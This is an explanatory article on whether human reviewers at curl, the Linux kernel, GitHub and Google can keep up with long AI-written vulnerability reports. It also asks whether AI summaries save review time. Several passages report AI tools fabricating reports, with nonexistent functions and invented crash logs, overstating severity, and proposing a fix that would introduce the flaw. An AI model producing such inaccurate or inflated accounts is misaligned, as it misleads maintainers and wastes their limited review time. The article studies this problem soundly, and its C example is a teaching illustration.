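# Can human reviewers keep pace with long AI-written security reports, and do AI summaries help?

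## What a vulnerability report claims and what its reviewer must check

A software vulnerability is a bug that lets an attacker do something the software's security rules forbid, such as reading another user's files or running commands on someone else's machine. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. Someone who suspects a vulnerability normally sends a written vulnerability report, with any supporting files, to the software's developers, often privately so that attackers do not learn of it first. The recipients have to judge whether the report is correct before they change any code.

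Language models can quickly find flaws in source code and write up each one at length, and some recipients now use an AI assistant to condense the reports or match their claims to the code. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other open-source projects, people without expertise can now find real vulnerabilities with minimal effort, and can produce convincing but invalid reports just as easily. How much an assistant helps depends on what a report claims and how long each claim takes to check.

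### From finder to public advisory

*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the roles in coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). A finder discovers the flaw, and a reporter, often the same person, tells the vendor, the product's maker. In an open-source project, the vendor is usually a handful of maintainers, who are responsible for the software and decide what to fix. Sometimes a coordinator helps the parties work together. The reviewer is whoever judges the report, whether a maintainer, a company's engineer or a hired security firm.

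Under the disclosure policy of curl, a tool and code library for transferring data, a person reporting a serious flaw files it on HackerOne, a website for vulnerability reports, where only a few trusted people can read it. Someone on the security team acknowledges the report, and the team investigates its claims and accepts or rejects them. Triage is the term for this first judgment of whether a report is real, new and serious, and who should handle it. For a flaw of high or critical severity, the team writes the fix in a private copy of the code and makes the fix public no more than 48 hours before the release. Less severe flaws go to curl's public issue tracker.

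An advisory accompanies the release and explains the flaw, its impact, the affected versions and any workaround. It carries a CVE number, an identifier from an international catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. One serious flaw can change the release schedule. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project had brought its next release forward to 14 October because of a single significant report, and would fix 21 less serious vulnerabilities in the same release.

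The period of secrecy before publication, called an embargo, usually has a time limit. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* lists some usual limits of at most 14 days on the mailing list for operating-system distributors, 45 days at CERT/CC, and 90 days under Google's policy. If a reviewer takes three weeks to get to a report, nearly half of a 45-day embargo has passed before the review starts.

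Reports pile up at triage. In curl, triage takes from hours to several days and usually occupies more than one member of the team (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick, according to Stenberg's talk of 6 October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

### Seven claims in a short report

Take an invented image library with this function, written in the programming language C:

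```c
static int parse_name(const uint8_t *p)
{
    char name[64];
    uint8_t n = *p++;      /* length, taken from the file */
    memcpy(name, p, n);    /* copies n bytes into name */
    name[n] = '\0';        /* marks the end of the text */
    return store_name(name);
}
```

The variable `name` has room for 64 bytes, while `n` can be as large as 255. A finder sends the maintainers this report:

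> `parse_name()` in `src/header.c` copies an image's name into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. The flaw affects versions 2.1 to 2.6, in builds that support the old file format. An attacker only has to send an image with a 200-byte name. When a program opens it with `img_open()`, the copy runs 136 bytes past the end of the buffer. The attacker can then run any code on the victim's machine. The severity is critical. The proposed fix is to return an error if the name is longer than 64 bytes.

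In fewer than a hundred words it makes seven claims, and each can be wrong while the others are right.

| Claim | What would show it false | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| File and function | The function does not exist, or it checks the length after all | Reading the code |
| Affected versions | A rewrite in 2.5 removed the flaw, or 2.0 already had it | Running the reproducer on each release, or reading the code's history |
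| Precondition: support for the old format | The failure also occurs without it, or needs a further setting that the report omits | Running the reproducer on different builds |
| How the attacker gets there: `img_open()` | Code that runs earlier rejects long names | Running the reproducer through `img_open()`, or reading the code on the way |
| Impact: the attacker runs code | A compiler safeguard stops the program first, so the attacker gets only a crash | Running a working exploit; a crash alone leaves the question open |
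| Severity: critical | Almost nobody builds the library with the old format | Knowing the threat model and the project's severity scale |
| Proposed fix | A name of exactly 64 bytes passes the new check, and the end marker lands one byte outside the buffer | Reading the fix, or running it with a 64-byte name |

A reproducer, often called a proof of concept, is an input or small program that triggers the reported failure. A threat model is a project's statement of which attackers and situations it defends against.

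A reviewer can check the first claim, the flaw's location, in minutes by reading the code, but an accurate location is little evidence for the other claims. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes an AI scanner that flagged a "critical" SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The flagged line existed and did build a query by joining pieces of text, which is how such flaws arise. But the inserted text was a constant that the programmers had written into the same file, so no attacker could influence it. An engineer had to trace where the value came from to find this out.

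Running a reproducer gives stronger evidence, provided it tests the project's actual code. CNCF describes reproducers that copy code out of a project and then attack the copy. For the invented library, a test program with its own copy of `parse_name()` would fail every time on a 200-byte name, even if `img_open()` rejected such names before they reached the real function. The reviewer needs a crafted image that enters the library where an attacker's image would.

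A reproducer that fails is harder to interpret. *Security bugs*, in the Linux kernel documentation, defines an issue that nobody can reproduce as not exploitable, and therefore not a security bug. That makes sense as a way to ration effort, but failing to reproduce a flaw doesn't prove that it is absent. A reviewer who builds the image library without the old format will see no crash, even though the flaw is still present in builds that include the format. OpenSSF has a softer rule for when a reporter has gone silent, which is to tell them that the project could not reproduce the issue and invite them to reopen it if they can.

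Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability depends on the project's threat model, which a reviewer can't check by running code. An image library has to open files from strangers, so a crafted file that takes over the program would count as a vulnerability under almost any threat model for it. The Linux kernel also parses files when it mounts a file system image, but *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, treats a bug triggered by a malicious image as a regular bug because only privileged users may mount such images. curl excludes flaws in features that are both off by default and documented as experimental, and it will probably exclude a flaw that lets a malicious server crash curl but do nothing worse. Under curl's rules, the verdict on the invented report could therefore depend on the phrase "in builds that support the old file format", which a careless summary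 might drop.

Even a written threat model leaves room for argument. The Linux kernel's threat model promises local users a fair share of resources, and in June 2026 a reader pointed out that, taken literally, this would make an unfair scheduler a security bug. Greg KH's reply in *Documentation* (2026), a thread on the kernel's mailing list, was to use "your best judgement". Severity is also open to argument. The curl project uses four severity levels and rejects the industry's usual numerical scores, which it thinks often fail to reflect all the factors. It rates a flaw that needs rare options or unusual timing as low, whatever severity the reporter gave it.

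### Real, a vulnerability, and new

The seven claims feed three separate judgments.

The reviewer must check whether the software does what the report describes. They can usually determine this by reading the code and running a reproducer.

A reviewer must check whether the reported behaviour is a vulnerability at all. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), behaviour with no security impact should not count as one. Many real bugs have no such impact. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, most reports to its security team describe regular bugs and come from people who did not know the kernel's threat model. Experts can also change their minds within an afternoon. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, told a mailing list that he had confirmed a seventh vulnerability for the next curl release and then retracted it as "just a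 bug".

The reviewer must check whether the reported flaw is new. According to Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026), analysts who support CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, look for existing CVE numbers and search old cases and publications. Those searches cannot find a report that someone else submitted privately the day before. The kernel's security team finds that bugs discovered with AI tools surface from several researchers at once, often on the same day. Comparing the texts of two reports is not enough to identify duplicates, because the CVE rules distinguish flaws by whether they can be fixed independently. If a second finder reports that the invented library's thumbnail feature crashes on long names, and the cause is the same missing check in `parse_name()`, one fix resolves both crashes and they share one CVE number. The reviewer has to know the cause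 of each crash to recognize this.

Programmes that publish success rates don't all measure the same thing. A true positive rate is the share of reviewed findings that reviewers judge to be real, where a finding is one flaw that a tool or person claims to have found. Programmes differ on what counts as real. A confirmed-vulnerability rate is the share of reports that the project accepts as vulnerabilities. If 90 of 100 reports describe real behaviour and the project accepts 15 of them as vulnerabilities, the true positive rate can be 90% while the confirmed-vulnerability rate is 15%. A reviewer still has to look at all 100 reports.

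### The arithmetic of keeping pace

The work that a stream of reports creates is a simple product:

hours needed = number of reports × (reading time + checking time)

The backlog grows whenever reviewing the incoming reports takes more hours than the team has. Suppose a team can spare 20 hours a week and each report takes four. If seven reports arrive each week, the team can finish five, so the backlog grows by two a week and passes 100 within a year, even if every report is excellent. That rate is realistic, since curl was getting more than one report a day by May 2026 (Willison, 2026, *The pressure*).

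In the October talk, Stenberg illustrated how lopsided the costs have become with an example from Contrast Security, which ran a simple scan with Claude Sonnet 4.6 over a business application of 1.8 million lines. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings, 1,000 of them rated high severity. Contrast assumed each finding would take 30 minutes of an engineer's time, at $72 an hour. The total would be 1,780 hours, most of a working year, and about $128,000, roughly 400 times the cost of the scan.

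Contrast Security sells security tools, including one that monitors software while it runs, and uses the same tests to advertise it. The number of findings and the fee were measured, but the half hour per finding is an assumption, and the $128,000 figure depends on it. Contrast concedes that not every finding has to be reviewed. Reviewing only the 1,000 high-severity ones would take 500 hours and cost $36,000. But curl and CNCF say a vulnerability report takes hours or days to review, so the example may well understate the cost per item for maintainers while overstating the number of items worth their time.

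Contrast also tried to reduce the number of findings before people saw them. A panel of three models voted on 523 findings, confirming 14.9% as true and marking 57% for further analysis, so it dismissed only about 28%. Security engineers later found that half of the findings that had passed the panel were false.

That leaves the time per finding. Contrast's half hour covers reading the finding, opening the source file, tracing the code and deciding, with no split between reading and checking, so what a faster reader would save depends on the split one assumes. For the 3,560 findings:

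| Assumed minutes, reading + checking | Saved by halving reading | Saved by halving checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 25 | 148 hours ($10,700) | 742 hours ($53,400) |
| 10 + 20 | 297 hours ($21,400) | 593 hours ($42,700) |
| 15 + 15 | 445 hours ($32,000) | 445 hours ($32,000) |

Longer checks widen the gap. If a report takes four hours to review, including 15 minutes of reading, halving the reading time saves about 3% of the total, and halving the checking time saves about 47%. A perfect summary that took no time to read would save about 6%.

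## curl: accurate reports that still take hours to review

Within about a year, the reports that curl receives went from mostly false to mostly accurate, while mostly the same people reviewed them. The reviewers' workload grew, partly because more reports came in and partly because each one took longer. If false claims had been most of the reviewers' work, the workload should have shrunk.

### From invented crashes to real bugs

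In September 2025 curl was getting three or four security reports a week. According to Stenberg, its security team of seven long-standing maintainers replied within the first hour on average. By his count, fewer than 5% of that year's reports described a real vulnerability.

A language model had made up many of the others, and a person had passed them on. Stenberg examined one of them in his October 2026 talk. The function it identified as faulty did not exist. The report also described a crash that never happened, with a made-up log from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program, and made-up contents of the processor's registers at the moment of the crash.

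At the time, curl ran a bug bounty, which pays people for the vulnerabilities they report. The project ended it on 1 February 2026 to remove the incentive to submit fabricated reports, and moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts curl's code. Fewer reports arrived in the next two weeks. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that it was too early to tell whether the drop would last or was only a side effect of the move, and that some fabricated reports had already reached the new inbox. He later called the move a mistake. On 1 March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards.

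Then the reports became accurate. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15–16%, and by 18 April Stenberg was describing a "high volume high quality flood". Better models would explain the change, and the end of the bounty probably doesn't, because other projects saw it too. Willison quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH), who said that AI-written reports to the Linux kernel had gone from obviously wrong to real about a month earlier.

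By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg described the reports as typically "very detailed and long". In October he wrote that fabricated reports had practically disappeared since the spring. AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the preceding few months.

### What Stenberg does with each report

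In May, Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on the list of reported issues. A report that turns out to be a vulnerability goes through roughly these steps:

1. He verifies the claim. This means reading the report and the code, running the reproducer if there is one, and asking the reporter about anything unclear.
2. He and the team decide whether the bug is a vulnerability and how serious it is. If curl's documentation already warns about the behaviour, it usually isn't one. They often look back at how they judged recent cases.
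3. He writes a patch, or improves the reporter's. This also shows whether the team has understood the flaw.
4. He works out when the bug entered the code, and so which versions have it.
5. He writes the advisory and settles its details with the reporter and the rest of the team.
6. The team carries the fix back to older versions that curl still maintains. For the release of 9 December 2026 that meant 43 patches for three older branches of the code, as Stenberg reported in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

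An ordinary bug needs the first three steps and can skip most of the rest.

In his October slides, Stenberg again estimated that assessing a report takes hours to days, and added that higher-quality reports take longer. He has not published a log of hours or anything that separates reading time from checking time. Some of the "days" may be waiting time, since the assessment includes questions to the reporter and discussion among several team members.

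The average report must take well under a day of work to handle, or the team could not have got through October. In the middle of that month, about ten new reports came in each day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, and he spent most of a week sorting, answering, fixing and dismissing them. At four hours each, ten reports would take 40 hours of work every day, so many must have taken far less, while a few took very long. The team could quickly judge more than 90% of submissions in recent years to be below high severity, but that only settles how urgent a report is. The team still has to work out afterwards whether a minor flaw is a vulnerability at all.

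### Why an accurate report can cost more than a fabricated one

A reviewer can reject a fabricated report at the first check that fails. If a function the report describes does not exist, nobody needs to work out which versions contain it or whether an attacker could reach it. An accurate report takes longer because each check it passes leads to another. Once the reproducer works, someone has to find out whether an attacker could create the same conditions, whether the documentation allows the behaviour, and how much harm it could do. Even if the bug is harmless to security, the project still has a bug to fix.

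Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to dismiss a fabricated report and three hours to deal with an accurate one. If one report in 20 is accurate, reviewing all 20 takes a little over nine hours. If 12 are accurate, it takes almost 39 hours, about four times as long for the same number of reports. The times are invented, but 12 in 20 is close to curl's rate in 2026, when about 15–16% of reports were vulnerabilities and about 43% were ordinary bugs.

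Fabricated reports also took up reviewers' time. An invented crash log for a function that does exist can lead a reviewer to try to reproduce a crash that never happened. Stenberg spoke of the burnout that comes from saying "This isn't real" many times a day, though a report needed no more work once he had said it.

The kind of flaw that AI tools find also makes reports take longer to review. Stenberg describes reports that depend on strange sequences of function calls or combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. The reproducer works and curl does misbehave, but the reviewer still has to judge whether any existing application would ever use curl that way, which requires knowing how people use it.

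People often advise Stenberg to ignore AI-written reports. He answers that this would leave users exposed to real vulnerabilities just because an AI had found them. Some of the maintainers also sell support for curl, and their customers pay partly for secure releases.

The review load has had effects beyond security work. Stenberg normally works 50-hour weeks on curl and adds a few hours late every night, and in May he wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. The maintainers then refused vulnerability reports for all of July. Within days they were reviewing a backlog of code contributions and filling gaps in the documentation, work that the reports had delayed. At the end of the month, Stenberg knew of no major incident caused by the pause, but he said it was too early to be sure.

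### Public reports and a higher bar

The ten reports a day in October led to the rule that flaws of low and medium severity go to curl's public issue tracker. Stenberg (2026) announced the rule, which took effect on 26 October 2026, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. A reporter who is unsure of the severity can still start on HackerOne, and the team will tell them where the report belongs.

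Each public report starts with a label marking it as awaiting assessment. The maintainers later replace this label with a severity level, or with "none" if they consider the problem just a bug, and anyone may dispute their decision. Stenberg concedes that a public report takes as much work as a private one, but he hopes more people will share the work by commenting on claims, checking fixes and helping with advisories. He had also noticed that whenever curl announced a set of fixes, researchers with AI tools immediately searched them for omissions and similar mistakes. If the fixes are public earlier, researchers can do this before the release.

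Attackers can also read the reports, which gives them some time before users receive the fix. Stenberg accepts this for less serious flaws. He is not very worried that someone will publish a serious flaw thinking it is minor, because reporters almost never understate their findings.

The team also discussed dismissing all low-severity vulnerabilities, but if curl refused a CVE number to a genuine one, another organisation could assign it on appeal. Instead, the project has gradually raised the bar for "low" and now more often treats the most far-fetched flaws as ordinary bugs. The maintainers then don't have to issue an advisory and a CVE number or carry the fix back to older versions, and nobody has to react to an announcement. A reviewer still has to understand each flaw before deciding that it is far-fetched.

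By October every report ran to hundreds of lines, often with the same explanation repeated several times. curl's policy now tells people to explain issues briefly in their own words and not to paste in long AI-generated explanations. The Linux kernel has a rule on length as well. In a guide for reporters that he wrote in the summer, Stenberg asked for a human-written opening paragraph that explains the problem and the harm it does in a few sentences. He says a good one saves the security team a lot of time. He also treats it as a test, because a reporter who can't write it has not understood the flaw well enough to report it. An AI summary of the report is short too, but it doesn't show the reviewer whether the reporter understood the flaw.

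Under the same guide, reports should include a reproducer, a patch and the earliest affected version. Each one completes part of a step that Stenberg would otherwise do himself. He writes that an imperfect patch still helps if it gets the team 80% of the way.

### Forty-five findings in one email

On 5 November, ten days after the new policy began, curl received its largest batch of reports in an automated email that listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). The email came from OSS-Scanner, a free service that periodically searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities and is run by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The curl maintainer Max Dymond had enrolled the project in late October. Anthropic's analysis rated one of the claimed vulnerabilities as medium severity and the other 44 as low.

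Each finding came with its own report and a reproducer, and many had a suggested patch. Stenberg posted all 45 on GitHub as separate issues, which took a little scripting and a lot of manual work, and spread them over several days to reduce the impact on the team.

Anthropic does not have people check these findings before it sends them. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes the company as calling the output "fully model-generated, without human review or triage". According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), human validation had become a bottleneck in Anthropic's own research, so the service leaves the checking to maintainers who opt in. The company warned that reports might overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong. It also said the service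 was for teams that already keep up with verified serious reports and have capacity to spare. It is doubtful that curl was such a team, since Stenberg had written two weeks before the email that all its key maintainers were overloaded.

Curl's maintainers confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, including the one that Anthropic had rated medium. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs.

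The remaining report described curl's correct way of doing something as the flaw and proposed an inferior way, which would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned of. In the invented image library, the equivalent would be a report that describes a working length check as the flaw and proposes removing it. An accurate summary of such a report would repeat the mistake. A reproducer might not expose it either, because running one shows what the software does, and the report was wrong about what the software should do. Catching the error required someone who knew why the code was written that way.

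Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, and 11% described a vulnerability. Among curl's other reports in 2026, about 59% described a real problem and 15–16% a vulnerability. Anthropic (2026) counts every real finding in its true positive rate, even flaws that maintainers decline to fix. A programme that did the same could score this batch at 91%. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but presented bugs as vulnerabilities far too readily.

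The higher bar for low severity explains some of the difference. At the usual rate, about seven of the 45 reports would have been vulnerabilities, so the gap is two borderline verdicts. The maintainers can also change such verdicts. They had confirmed six vulnerabilities after assessing 34 of the reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, but the final count was five, so they must have changed their minds about at least one.

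An earlier test of the scanner had gone much better. Penetration testers, who attack systems to find weaknesses, examined 97 of its findings in 48 projects. Help Net Security reports that 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was invalid. But those findings were all rated high or critical, and the testers did not maintain the software. Nearly everything in curl's batch was low severity, where it is hardest to tell a vulnerability from a bug and the distinction depends most on the project's own rules.

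Involving a person does not guarantee that a higher share of the reported issues will be vulnerabilities. In June a security engineer from the firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. A week later the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, as Stenberg noted in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. The issues varied in severity, though, and the engineer may not have presented all of them as vulnerabilities.

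Length was again one of Stenberg's main complaints about the November batch. He wrote that the reports were excessively long even when the issue was simple, and that human reporters still easily do better on this. If each of the 45 reports ran to only 200 lines, the low end of the "hundreds" he had described in October, the team had 9,000 lines to read.

The long reports slowed the maintainers again when they wrote the fixes. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to work through the overlong report and then write the fix. By 18 November, 13 days after the email, eleven of the bugs were still outstanding, and nobody had analysed the 23 that Anthropic had listed as ordinary. Stenberg doesn't say how many hours the batch took. A condensed version of each report would probably have helped at this stage, since the maintainers had already decided that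 the bug was real and needed to know where it was and what caused it.

### What curl has gained

Stenberg regards the reports as good for curl, despite the work they create for its maintainers, because the bugs were already in the code and each confirmed report leads to a fix. He says the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November. He also values the reproducers, which maintainers can turn into permanent tests that will catch the bugs if they return. Building a reproducer used to be among the hardest parts of a reporter's work, but now it takes a prompt or two.

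The most valuable report of the year also came from OSS-Scanner. On 15 September, before Anthropic launched the scanner publicly, its employee Luna Tong used it to find a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. A malicious server could exploit the error during an upload to run its own code on the user's machine. This was the significant flaw that led curl to move up its October release, and only the third since 2021 that the project had rated high severity.

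Tong's report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and the maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours. Stenberg called both the report and the reproducer "awesome" and urged people to read them in full. The maintainers then had to work out how dangerous the flaw was. A successful attack requires an upload of about the right size, a particular pattern of memory use, and several other conditions, and the most likely result of an attempt is a crash. They therefore rated the flaw high rather than critical.

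Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption library many programs use, told Help Net Security that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done" for an engineer, who can verify it right away. That is true of a flaw that lets a server take over a machine, because nobody would dispute that it is a vulnerability. But for most of the November findings, a reproducer could show only that curl misbehaved, not whether the misbehaviour mattered.

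It is harder to say how much harm the minor fixes prevent. Stenberg says AI tools tend to find problems that no user ever ran into, and he calls the November ones more theoretical. SecurityWeek correspondent Arghire reports that more than 30 billion devices use curl, yet there are no public reports of anyone successfully exploiting a flaw in it. This is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless, because attackers do not always get caught, but it supports Stenberg's doubts about spending so much time on the least likely ones.

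He has said curl may reconsider taking part in OSS-Scanner if the findings stay this trivial. Leaving might not save much work, because he also thinks someone else with a capable model would probably have found the same flaws and reported them separately.

A second batch of 25 findings, all low severity, arrived in the first week of December. The team postponed all of them until after the 9 December release, for which it already had 19 vulnerabilities to publish.

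## The Linux kernel and GitHub: rules for shorter reports and fewer of them

A long report has to be cut down to the facts that matter, which an AI assistant can do after it arrives or the reporter can do before sending it. In May 2026, the Linux kernel's developers and GitHub both asked reporters to shorten their reports and check their findings more thoroughly.

### Five to ten reports a day

The kernel's security team works through a private mailing list. In March 2026 Willy Tarreau, a longtime kernel maintainer, said the list had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day in about two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. That is at least an eightfold rise, even counting only working days. Most of the reports were correct, though different people often reported the same bug.

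The reports' accuracy was new. In 2025 Greg Kroah-Hartman was seeing about one AI-hallucinated report a week, a rate he called "not bad overall" in LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025). By the summer of 2026, he wrote in *LLMs and the kernel security process* (2026), the networking developers were taking the brunt of the flood of reports. His slides list the ways the security team has adapted, including funding for a full-time developer to help with the mailing list.

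OpenSSL saw a similar rise. In August its team told Infosecurity Magazine that its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 reports and enquiries combined a month, up from about nine.

Code contributions have put pressure on maintainers too. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers about proposed code changes, not vulnerability reports. In projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers estimated that nearly a third of the changes they receive are "low quality or AI-generated". That category includes both good AI-written changes and bad human-written ones, so the estimate is a poor measure of quality. The large projects also had the most complaints about slow reviews, even though they have more people to share the work.

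Three in four maintainers in the survey use AI to vet submissions, usually to summarise a change or look for logic errors. People who use AI estimated that it cuts their review time by more than 40%, but reported smaller savings on difficult work. Roughly a fifth of developers said AI makes them slower on the most complex tasks.

### What each kernel rule saves

Tarreau had been tightening the kernel's instructions for reporters since at least November 2025, when he proposed insisting on plain text because AI-generated reports were arriving in unreadable formats. He posted a longer set of rules on 3 May 2026. Greg KH approved them, and the kernel's documentation maintainer accepted a revised version nine days after the posting.

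Every security report, whoever or whatever wrote it, must give the affected versions, a description of the problem, a reproducer, and any conditions the bug depends on. The team will not process a report without a version. For AI-assisted reports, the Linux kernel documentation adds five points:

| Rule | Work it saves the reviewer | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Length: put a clear summary and the critical details first | Searching pages of text for the affected files, versions and impact | Checking that those details are true |
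| Formatting: plain text only | Picking facts out of formatting marks, and cleaning up text to quote or forward it | The whole technical judgment |
| Impact: verifiable facts, no speculation | Reading and rebutting invented consequences | Deciding whether the stated effect breaks a security rule |
| Reproducer: supply one and test it thoroughly | Working out how to trigger the bug | Running it, and judging whether an attacker could create the same conditions |
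| Fix: propose one, test it, and name the change that introduced the bug | Writing a first patch and dating the bug | Reviewing the patch |

The rules on length and formatting save only reading and handling time, which is a small part of a four-hour review. They help more with reports that need little review. If a maintainer fixed the bug last month, or the report belongs with another team, the reviewer mainly needs to find the file name and version. According to the documentation, a significant share of reports describe bugs that the developers have already fixed.

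The impact rule gives an example of a claim that a reviewer can test: "this bug permits any user to gain CAP_NET_ADMIN", the privilege to configure the network. Under the rule, reporters should also have their AI tool read the kernel's threat model, which Tarreau added to the documentation at the same time. Kroah-Hartman had previously written "over and over" that the kernel trusts hardware once a driver is attached to it. With a written threat model, maintainers no longer need to write those replies, and some reporters will find the answer there and not send a report.

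The rule on fixes is based on the observation that many AI tools write code better than they evaluate it. According to the documentation, even a wrong fix can save time by helping the maintainer understand the bug. If the reporter can't test a fix because that would take rare hardware or an almost extinct network protocol, the documentation says the bug is probably not a security bug. This rough filter spares maintainers some reports about code that almost nobody runs.

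### Bugs found with AI count as public

Anyone who used AI to find a kernel bug must also treat the bug as public. The reporter sends the report to the maintainers of the affected code and to a public mailing list, but withholds the reproducer until a maintainer asks for it.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, argued for this on 6 May in the same mailing-list thread as Greg KH. The security list exists to keep bugs secret until they are fixed, but a bug found with ordinary AI tools isn't secret, because other people running those tools on the same code will find it too. Secrecy also leads to duplicate reports, because reporters can't see what others have sent. In a 17 May post quoted in TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug hunters have ruined Linux security mailing list*, Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and said people were spending all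 their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug had been fixed a week or a month earlier.

Tarreau thought the argument was "only 99.9% true", because a reporter's skill with the tool matters, and luck matters even more. He wanted an exception for people who were fairly confident that nobody had repeated their work. Two days later he was less sympathetic to objections. He had asked a model on his own computer to search the kernel's networking code for one class of bug, and without a hint it had found one that somebody else had recently published. The final rule doesn't include the exception he wanted.

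Greg Kroah-Hartman backed Torvalds, partly for a different reason. He said that companies running the models can see their output and feed it back into later models. That reason would not apply to a model on the reporter's own computer. In *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, he recommends local models because they keep everything private. Tarreau's experiment suggests that a bug may not stay private even then, since another person's model can find it independently.

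Joshua Peisach objected in the thread that publishing a bug draws attackers' attention to something few people knew about. In reply to him and Greg KH, Tarreau wrote that criminals were probably using such bugs already, and that withholding reproducers would slow less skilled attackers. Tarreau's own count gives Peisach's objection some support. The team saw about one duplicate a day in the week before 8 May, so if the list was still receiving five to ten reports a day, most had no known duplicate. The true overlap is probably larger, because others may have found the same bugs and kept quiet, but the count doesn't show that every AI-found bug is already known to someone else.

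The main gain for reviewers is that reporters can search the public list before sending anything. Maintainers can also answer a duplicate with a link, but they lose immediate access to the reproducer, which is often the quickest way to check a report. Tarreau called this a "gray zone" because getting the reproducer now takes a second message. He also worried that maintainers who had never received a security report might find a long, machine-written one intimidating.

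Other projects were making similar changes. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, pointed to the developers of BIND, Unbound and PowerDNS, programs that look up internet addresses. curl's October policy differs because it makes reports public according to severity, regardless of how someone found the bug.

### GitHub and Google ask for proof

GitHub rewrote its bug bounty rules in May and now requires a working proof of concept that shows what an attacker can achieve. A report that says a flaw "could lead to" something, without showing that it does, is incomplete. Researchers may use AI, but they have to validate its output before submitting it. A good report has a short summary, steps to reproduce the problem with supporting evidence, and a statement of its impact. GitHub complains that background and filler in longer reports bury the finding.

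This requirement saves reviewers more work than the kernel's rule on reproducers does, because the reporter has to demonstrate the harm as well as the failure. It also makes some real flaws harder to report. For example, someone who finds a missing permission check but can't build an attack around it could submit only an incomplete report.

A working attack doesn't always demonstrate a vulnerability. GitHub says it often receives well-written, technically accurate reports from people who misunderstand where its security boundary lies. For example, a reporter might show that a repository can run an attacker's script on the computer of anyone who checks out its code. GitHub doesn't count this as a flaw in its product, because the user chose to trust the repository. Because the attack works when tested, a reviewer has to know this rule to reject the report.

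Reporters who ignore GitHub's list of excluded issues risk a lower reputation score on HackerOne, but that matters little to someone who has no reputation yet. In July, GitHub (2026) limited people without a sufficient track record to four initial submissions. The limit applies to each person, so a hundred newcomers could still send 400 reports.

GitHub also cut its public rewards to $250 for a low-severity flaw and $5,000 for a high-severity one. It created a permanent invitation-only programme that pays $1,000 and $20,000 for the same levels and gives members faster responses. Researchers qualify with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings.

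Google's experience suggests that demanding proof may not be enough. Its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program pays people who report flaws in open-source software. In March the programme began to require stronger evidence for some kinds of reports, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Reporters could, for example, reproduce the bug in OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, or get a fix accepted. From 1 October the programme stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities, and an update is due in the first quarter of 2027. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes the decision to a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions that overwhelmed the reviewers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, also describes many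 of the submissions as invalid.

So fabricated or worthless reports were still a serious problem at Google months after they had practically disappeared at curl. This may be partly because Google was paying for reports and curl no longer was, but the two programmes differ in many other ways.

### What a shorter report can leave out

A short report can be true but misleading if it leaves out a condition. For example, a test program run with administrator rights might crash the kernel by applying a malformed network setting. "A malformed setting crashes the kernel" is true, but it sounds like a vulnerability. If only an administrator can apply the setting, the crash is probably an ordinary bug, like the crashes that malicious file system images cause.

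The kernel's rules guard against this by requiring every report to include permissions, configuration options and timing. GitHub's three-part format has no separate section for conditions, so reporters have to put them in the steps or the impact statement. Google prefers even less text for some of its other bounties. Its announcement, quoted in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*, describes the most effective reports as concise and "containing only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts".

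A reproducer can reveal a condition missing from the report. The network test fails when the reviewer runs it as an ordinary user, so the reviewer can ask why. But if the bug depends on a rare option that happens to be switched on in the reviewer's test machine, the crash will occur and the reviewer won't learn that the option matters.

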